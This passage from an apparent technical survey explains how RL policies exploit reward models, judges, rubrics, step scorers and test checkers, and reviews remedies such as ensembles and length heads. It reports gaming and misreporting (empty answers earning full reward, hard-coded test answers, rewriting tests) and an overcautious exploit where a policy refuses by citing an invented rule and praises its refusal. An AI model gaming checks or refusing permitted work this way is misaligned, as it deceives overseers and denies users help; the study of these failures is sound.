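
### What a gold model leaves out

All of these curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model's judgements are from what people want. Gao and colleagues called this omission the main limitation of their work. If a gold model is trained on misleading labels, it repeats their mistakes, the proxy learns them, and they count as correct in the experiment.

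The riddle about the sponge is an example. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". Anyone who measures quality by the gold model's score would count the change from "A sponge" to the pothole answer as an improvement.

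Errors of this kind can move the real peak a long way. Suppose the gold score follows the invented best-of-n curve, d − 0.25d², and optimisation also exploits the gold model's errors, which reduces the real gain to people by another 0.25d². The real gain is then d − 0.5d², which peaks at 1 nat. At 4 nats, where the gold score reaches its maximum of 1.00, the real gain has fallen back to zero. Neither a larger proxy nor more labels from the gold model would reveal this loss, because both only bring the proxy closer to the gold model.

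If optimisation exploits the gold model's errors in this way, the peak in a gold-model experiment comes too late. Such experiments are good for comparing designs, such as whether doubling the data or doubling the size of the reward model helps more. To decide when to stop optimising, developers need ratings of the optimised policy's responses from careful judges who did not supply the training labels.

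## Choosing between scalar scorers, written judgements, rubrics and checkers

Most of the reward models discussed so far process a response once and return a single number. In 2025 and 2026, developers also trained policies against language models that write a judgement, rubrics that a model applies item by item, scorers of intermediate steps, and programs that check the answer. Each type misses different parts of the true objective, so policies exploit them in different ways.

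Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, with a short explanation. The policy outputs a function that sorts the list in place and returns the element in the middle position, along with the false claim that it works for lists of any length. When the length is even, the median is the average of the two middle values. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but this function returns 3. Sorting in place also reorders the user's list, which could break another part of the program.

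### A single number

A scalar scorer, which developers usually train on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. If it gives 1.8 to a function with an error and 1.9 to a correct one, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether the difference comes from the error or only from the wording.

Such a scorer can learn to respond to anything in the text, but it must find any error in one pass through the network. It cannot run the function or work through a test case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) of DeepSeek point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that developers also cannot improve the score by sampling the scorer repeatedly, because the score is fixed.

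Its main advantage is that it is faster and cheaper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) estimates that models answering in one pass take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while models that generate text typically take half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. These figures are rough, since they depend on model size, text length and hardware.

Policies exploit scalar scorers mainly through surface features. One attack in the *HARVE* benchmark, hedge stripping, removes expressions of uncertainty. A 3-billion-parameter scorer preferred the sound response in only 21% of the pairs testing this attack. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a sentence containing the word "dense" wrote two acceptable ones, and a 27-billion-parameter scorer gave them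 33.1 and 8.0. A policy can raise its reward by exploiting such differences without serving the user any better.

### A written judgement

A generative judge is a language model that writes its assessment as text, from which a program extracts the score. For the median function, it might trace the code on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, write that the result should be 2.5, and give 4 out of 10. When a response is hard to assess, it can use more computation by writing a longer assessment. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two and can therefore represent preferences that form a cycle.

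DeepSeek's researchers trained a pointwise judge with 27 billion parameters in two stages. First, a pretrained model wrote principles for judging the responses to each query, a critique of the responses and a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The researchers discarded outputs with wrong scores and queries the model always judged correctly, then fine-tuned the judge on the rest. In the second stage, they trained the judge with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 if it scored the best response highest and −1 otherwise.

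The principles can improve accuracy substantially. On difficult chat comparisons, an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with a filtered set that GPT-4o had written. Part of the last gain results from the filtering itself, which kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict on the same comparisons.

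If a judge samples its text, several independent judgements can be combined by voting. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this by adding up the scores, so eight judgements give a total between 8 and 80 and allow finer distinctions than a single score. A separate scalar model can help by filtering out poor critiques. They report that more sampling could improve accuracy more than using a larger judge, but this result comes from fixed benchmarks and does not show that a policy trained against the voting judge would be better.

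Writing is expensive when every training response needs a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
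| High | 982 | 89.3 |

In their policy training, the reasoning judge needed as many processors as the policy. Switching to pairwise judgements, which are far more numerous, made training take about six times as long.

### Which judge trains the better policy?

Two experiments optimised policies against judges that reason and judges that answer directly, and they reached opposite results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. The direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning.

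Three different policies were then trained against these judges using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With direct judges, the policies eventually received nearly the maximum training reward while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

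When the researchers read the responses, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it, mark the end of the response and add a note praising the refusal. For the question about the median, it might have replied that platform rules prohibit writing functions and that this was the correct answer. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. It still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to rule it out. It also won about 90% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

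In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. It answered without reasoning and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They trained policies with online DPO.

At every size, the reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's verdicts more accurately than the direct judges did. Yet training with the direct judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The policies' peak ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about two comparisons in three. With more training, one reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy.

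The results can be reconciled because, in both experiments, the judge that did better resembled the gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as often as before (85.1 against 85.9), but policies exploited it much as they exploited a direct judge. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues had also learned by reinforcement learning alone. Imitating how the gold judge reaches its verdicts may therefore matter more than reasoning itself, although neither paper tests this directly.

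Neither experiment shows which judge leads to responses that people prefer. In the first, the reasoning judges succeeded because of an exploit that also worked on the gold judge. In the second, a different judge preferred the direct judge's policy in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show a preference either way. In one setting, 94% of that policy's responses began with the same line.

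A larger judge is a safer choice than one that reasons for longer. In a rough fit by Raychev and colleagues, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 116 to 136 Elo points. For direct judges, the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

### A rubric marked item by item

A rubric divides the assessment into criteria, each with a weight. A judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

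reward = (weight of desired items met + weight of undesired items avoided) / total weight

The table shows it applied to the median function. The lenient judge accepts the claim that the function works for any length as evidence that it does.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right result for odd lengths | 3 | yes | yes |
| Averages the middle values for even lengths | 3 | no | yes |
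| Explains the method | 1 | yes | yes |
| Changes the user's list (undesired) | 1 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.50** | **0.88** |

Unlike a scalar score, this result shows the developer what went wrong. But a rubric can only reward what somebody listed, and a weighted sum cannot make credit for one item depend on another. A function that never returns the right result would still earn 0.25 for including an explanation and leaving the list unchanged. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating in *Rubrics as Rewards*. This worked better overall than fixed weights, but it is harder to interpret.

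Language models usually write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had them produce 7 to 20 items per prompt from a reference answer. Viswanathan and colleagues first collected responses of varying quality, then asked a larger model to list the ways a response could fail. The judge can be an off-the-shelf model or one trained for the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge learns to match the median verdict of several frontier models. For items with a definite value, the judge also has to extract that value for a program to check.

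Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with plain ratings by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. They tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
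| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the advantage over plain ratings can come from the reference answer, since adding a reference answer to plain ratings raised the score by nearly eight points. HealthBench also favours rubrics because it uses them to mark responses. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so an exploit that raised its scores without improving the responses could have counted as progress.

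Viswanathan and colleagues included scalar scorers in their comparison. They sampled pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, used different methods to label the better response in each pair, and ran DPO on the labels. The checklist method combined a 72-billion-parameter judge with small programs for items that code could check. The single-rating method used the same judge without a checklist.

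| Source of the labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Scalar scorer (Skywork) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| Scalar scorer (ArmoRM) | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Judge, single rating | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs, with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test how well models follow instructions with detailed requirements. A scalar scorer did better on AlpacaEval (scored here with a correction for length), which tests general requests. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The policy also trained on a fixed set of pairs, which gave it little opportunity to find exploits. Even so, in early trials it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct and relevant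 answer.

Marking items separately takes a lot of computation. Sampling 25 scores for every item took the team 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Sampling five took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a design that may need less computation, in which a linear classifier attached to a frozen model estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion.

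### How policies exploit rubrics

Adding a rubric does not make a weak judge robust. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave rubrics written by the gold judge to their largest direct judge, the direct judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still exploited it.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge that graded responses against the rubrics. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses for reference. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of rubric items newly credited to the policy that all three reference models rejected.

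With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about equally.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response left unsaid or unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

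A stronger judge cannot compensate for an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

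The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only about 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet confirmed this explanation by changing the weights. Their reference judges are also models, which may share blind spots.

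Some remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates exploits before training and repairs the rubric accordingly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes random rubric items at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on the same ones every time. Removing 30% to 50% of the items worked best.

### Scores for intermediate steps

A step-level scorer, or process reward model, receives the prompt and the solution so far and scores each step. Developers train it on steps that people have marked, or they label each step by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. If the model has a scalar output, one pass can score every step, so running it takes little more compute than running an ordinary scalar scorer.

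Reinforcement learning usually needs one reward for the whole solution, so developers must combine the step scores. Suppose a scorer gives 0.98 and 0.40 to the two steps of the median answer. The table shows what happens if the policy adds a harmless closing remark that scores 0.95, or replaces the whole answer with an empty opening that scores 1.00.

| Response | Sum | Last step | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
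| Original answer | 1.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Original answer with a closing remark | 2.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Empty opening only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding up the scores from a step-level scorer rewards padding. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this sum is a primary cause of exploits with such scorers, and that using the minimum of the future step scores instead substantially reduces those exploits. But the minimum can favour a response that attempts nothing, because such a response contains no mistakes.

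Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in practice in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only step-level scores as the reward. For Skywork's scorer, which estimated the chance of eventual success, they used the last step's score. For Qwen's scorer, which checked for the first error, they used the lowest score.

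With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

The researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the second reward came from style. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy had averaged 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from correct solutions.

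A scorer's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist another. An attack that searched directly for high-scoring tokens added 100 of them to flawed solutions, which raised the small Skywork scorer's average on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack failed to raise the Qwen scorer's average, but reinforcement learning defeated that scorer fastest.

AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might do better with the same scorers. But the experiment is good evidence against using step scores as the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining step scores with a check of the final answer, which would have given the empty opening no reward.

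### A program that checks the answer

A programmatic checker receives the final answer or the code and usually returns 0 or 1. It needs no training, but somebody has to supply a reference answer or tests. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but running a large test suite can take longer than generating the response.

A checker is not a learned function, so confident wording cannot raise its score. But checkable rewards are less robust against reward hacking than some developers assume, because they leave out everything they don't check. Gunjal and colleagues make this clear by describing a checkable reward as a rubric with a single item.

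Suppose the test suite for the median function contains three lists, all of odd length. The faulty function passes every test and earns a reward of 1. Adding a list of even length would expose the error, but not the fact that the function reorders the user's list. A policy could also pass the original three tests by writing a function that recognises those lists and returns stored answers.

GRPO can quickly reinforce such a trick. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts passes, its normalised reward is +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If the successful attempt used stored answers, training strongly reinforces using them. If all eight fail, that prompt provides no training signal, even if some attempts were nearly right.

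Checking only the final result also ignores how the policy reached it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a guess with invented working can receive the same reward as a valid derivation. They also describe policies that rewrite the tests, a form of reward tampering, so developers need to prevent the policy from changing them.

Some supposedly programmatic checks use a language model as a judge to compare answers with the reference, because a correct answer can take many forms. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests such judges with strings that contain no answer, such as "Thought process:" or a claim that the answer is correct. One part of the study used only judges that accepted at least one of these strings about 10% of the time. With such a judge, a policy that writes the accepted string in 4% of its responses earns about one undeserved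 reward per training step.

Checkable rewards therefore remove one source of error but remain proxies. They are most reliable when the tests cover nearly everything that matters. For the median function, a developer could compare the results with a trusted implementation on thousands of random lists and check that the original list stays unchanged. The random lists would catch a function that only returns stored answers. A translation has no comparable test. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example in which a program gave full marks for Spanish to a jumble of fragments from several languages, while the judge marking the checklist gave the same text zero.

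*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combined checkable rewards for problems with definite answers with rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### What laboratories report using

Laboratories describe a mix of forms in their papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek write that good rewards in specific domains come mainly from hand-written rules and controlled environments, and propose a generative judge for everything else. NVIDIA used learned reward models to train Nemotron-Cascade for chat. Researchers at Scale AI use rubrics. Viswanathan and colleagues, in work done partly at Apple, combine a checklist with programs.

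These are research papers, mostly using small open policies, so they do not establish how the companies trained their main commercial products. Cost also influences the choice. Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common in rubric-based training, partly because strong ones are much more expensive to run.

None of these experiments compares all five forms on the same task, so matching forms to tasks requires some judgement. A sensible approach is to use a program for whatever it can check reliably, and another form for the most important things the program leaves out. The second form needs enough weight to matter, but not so much that exploiting it yields more reward than passing the program's check.

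| Kind of task | Main reward | Useful addition | Exploit to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with one final answer | Program that compares answers | Judge or step-level scorer for the working | Guesses with invented working |
| Code with a clear specification | Protected tests with random inputs | Rubric for side effects and readability | Stored answers, altered tests |
| Instructions with many requirements | Checklist, with programs where possible | Item requiring a direct answer | Overviews, partly met requirements |
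| Expert questions with open answers | Rubric based on reference answers, with a strong judge | Overall rating without the rubric | Long answers with more false claims |
| General chat at large scale | Large scalar scorer | Written judgements on a sample | Padding, missing hedges, favoured phrases |
| Creative writing | Large scalar scorer or direct judge | Frequent human comparisons | Repeated openings, self-praise |
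| Long tasks for agents | Program that checks the final state | Rubric for the record of actions | Tampering with tests, tools or logs |

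## Restricting, combining and penalising reward models

A developer who uses a scalar scorer for chat still has to deal with padding, missing hedges and favoured phrases. They can restrict the model class to exclude functions that reward a known exploit, or train several scorers, which may not all overrate the same responses. They can also penalise the policy for moving towards responses whose scores nobody has checked. Each remedy depends on an assumption about where the errors lie and can remove real preferences along with the errors.

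### A separate output for length

Length is the easiest false signal to isolate, because a program can measure it exactly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on the same network, one for a quality score q and one for a length score l. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

loss = −log σ(q(A) + l(A) − q(B) − l(B)) + |corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length) + |w_q · w_l|

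where A is the preferred response, and w_q and w_l are the weight vectors of the two heads. The Bradley–Terry term fits the sum of the scores to the labels. The correlation terms, computed over a batch of responses, push q towards zero correlation with length and make l follow length closely. The last term keeps the weight vectors at right angles. After training, developers discard the length head and optimise the policy against q alone.

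The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the labels on held-out comparisons.

| Held-out comparisons | Ordinary reward model | Quality head only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
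| Preferred response is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred response is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Policies trained against the quality head also did better. GPT-4 rated them above policies trained against the ordinary reward model at equal response lengths from about 210 tokens upwards. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms. Eight student raters also preferred them to policies trained with a simple penalty per token.

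The constraint excludes any score that rises steadily with length, even if the rise reflects a true preference for thoroughness. If the true value has correlation ρ with length, no score that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation above √(1 − ρ²) with the true value. This limit is 0.92 for ρ = 0.4, a small loss, but only 0.6 for ρ = 0.8. Some of the drop from 86.8% to 82.4% may come from this effect, but we cannot tell from these labels how much.

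Length can still affect q when the overall correlation is zero. The batches mix many kinds of prompt, so q could reward padding in essays and terseness in code, and the two effects could cancel out. Developers should therefore check the correlation separately for each important kind of task.

### A sparse sum of positive factors

Most false signals are harder to measure than length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose a constraint that does not require anyone to name them. The reward is a sum over K factors:

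r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K, with every θ and Φ at least zero

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor across all responses. The model learns a probability distribution for each of these numbers, starting from prior distributions that favour small values. Training maximises

log-probability of the labels − η × (KL divergence of the θ and Φ distributions from their priors)

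A factor therefore keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty on that weight. This discourages the reward model from relying on many weak cues, such as turns of phrase slightly more common in preferred answers. It could also suppress a preference that matters greatly but rarely affects the labels, such as a preference for warnings about dangerous drug interactions.

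Any reward with a lower limit can be rewritten with positive factors, because the network that computes θ is very flexible and adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. Most of the restriction on the reward model comes from the priors, not from requiring positive factors.

On comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, also improved for both of the small Gemma models that the team trained:

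| Model and number of comparisons | Ordinary | Sparse factors | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |

The gain from sparse factors shrank when the models had ten times as much data, as we would expect if the priors mainly reduce estimation error. In another test, on RewardBench, the sparse model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000.

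The evidence about policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with 8 billion parameters and reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks. However, the individual scores in their table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks. Two human experts compared the first policy with the model it was trained from, preferring the policy in 51% of comparisons and the original model in 31%. That comparison does not show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have worked as well. A best-of-n test is more directly relevant. In that test, the ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation, while the sparse model stayed in line with the gold reward.

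### Editing the reward head against known exploits

Sometimes developers have examples of an exploit but no way to measure it. *HARVE* describes an edit for this case that needs no further training. It uses the benchmark's pairs of good and flawed responses, where the flaw might be a false claim of authority:

1. Find the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed response.
2. For each kind of exploit, average the difference between the network's internal representations of the flawed and the good responses. The result is a direction in the space of representations.
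3. Combine the directions for all the chosen exploits, and compute the matrix P that projects any vector onto the space they span.
4. Replace the reward head's weight vector w with

w_new = w − α × P × w

With α = 1, moving a representation along any of these directions no longer changes the score. With a larger α, moving towards the exploit lowers the score.

To illustrate the drawback with an invented example, suppose the reward head has two features and gives a weight of 2 to evidence and 1 to a confident tone. The flawed responses that it scores too highly sound more confident but also seem to offer more evidence, so the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1, the new weights are 0.8 and −0.6. The edit removes the reward for this mixture, but evidence now counts for less than half as much as before, and confidence is penalised even where it is justified.

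The team edited each of the benchmark's eight reward models against its three or four weakest kinds of exploit. This raised the models' preference for the good response on those exploits by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary comparisons. On the other kinds of exploit, five models improved and three got slightly worse. One model's accuracy on difficult mathematics comparisons fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, which suggests that the edit removed something useful.

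All eight models used an α above 1, so their scores now fall as a response moves towards the targeted exploits. A policy trained against them might learn to hedge everything or avoid legitimate references to authority. The study did not train any policies against the edited models, so nobody yet knows how long the improvement would last under optimisation.

### Averages, minimums and spreads

Combining reward models does not require knowing the exploits in advance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The third rule treats disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty.

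Suppose three reward models score a sound response, a response that exploits a flaw in model 1, and a padded response that exploits a flaw they all share. The table uses λ = 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Exploits model 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
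| Exploits all three | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

If the policy can find only the first two responses, the mean ranks the exploit higher, while the minimum and the variance rule rank the sound response higher. Once the policy finds the padded response, all three rules rank it highest. The variance rule subtracts almost nothing from its score because the models all give it nearly the same score.

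The scores need a common zero point before the ensemble takes their minimum. If model 3 happened to subtract 10 from all its scores for a prompt, its score would always be the lowest, and the ensemble would rank responses exactly as model 3 does. To avoid this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Changing the scale of the scores also means resetting λ, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this.

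Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models. Each ensemble had five members, which were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. In one condition, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance rule, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

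Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first four or five members.

### Why members share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each five times per task. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data, but they disagreed about responses chosen by best-of-n. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run, which tended to overrate the same responses.

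Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble whose members came from five runs.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors that the policy could exploit. On the helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data,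 where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the judge, which hides that model's own biases. In the other study, a judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, which had not seen those data.

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If m models are equally accurate and every pair has errors with correlation c, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models:

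m / (1 + c × (m − 1))

If the correlation between the models' errors is c = 0.2, five models are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. At c = 0.5, five are equivalent to 1.7, and even infinitely many would be equivalent to only 2. Adding one model with different pretraining can therefore help more than adding several that differ only in their seed. But the formula assumes a fixed correlation, whereas optimisation selects for responses on which the models' errors coincide.

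### Recent tests of ensembles

In the RewardBench table above, ensembles scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than a single model in three of four settings and lower in the fourth. The sparse factor model beat the ensembles in all four settings and requires training only one network. These tests measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so they may miss the main benefit of an ensemble under optimisation.

Unequal weights can help when some ensemble members are much better than others. Wang and colleagues used four small language models to score candidate answers to school mathematics problems by the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They fitted the weights on 200 problems with known answers and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate was correct, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

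| Model that wrote the answers | Random candidate | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Fitted weights helped most when strong models judged the answers of a weaker one. Some weights were negative, so an unreliable scorer can still contribute if it is wrong in a consistent way. But fitting weights requires trusted answers. Weights fitted to human ratings would also reflect the raters' biases.

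The main practical objection to ensembles is the extra computation, since each member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging specialised reward models, lists versions that need less. Developers can share one network between several output heads, train a small set of extra parameters for each member, or average the parameters of several trained models into one. In the work it cites, the extra parameters worked better against reward hacking than separate heads. All these methods save computation by sharing more of the network, which probably makes the members' errors more alike.

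Scorers built for different purposes provide a more independent check. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator against CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its description. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and a second score for matching the description by 6.2%, but two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Averaging the four changes would have hidden these falls, because the average was still positive.

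### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

The remaining approach leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The usual KL penalty does this, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a different measure of distance gives a better guarantee. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the behaviour of the reference policy, and the two may differ by any amount elsewhere.

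Their measure is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = (average of π(y) / π₀(y) over responses y from the optimised policy) − 1

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises a policy far less than χ² does for making a very rare response common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, a policy raised the probability of some responses from one in a billion to 1%. The KL divergence was about 0.15 nats, while χ² is about 100,000.

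The guarantee follows from a short argument about P and T, the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy.

1. A correlation of r means that P = r × T + √(1 − r²) × E. Under the reference policy, the remainder E has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with T.
2. When the policy changes, the average of E can rise by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
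3. The gain in P is therefore at most r × (gain in T) + √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. Rearranging gives

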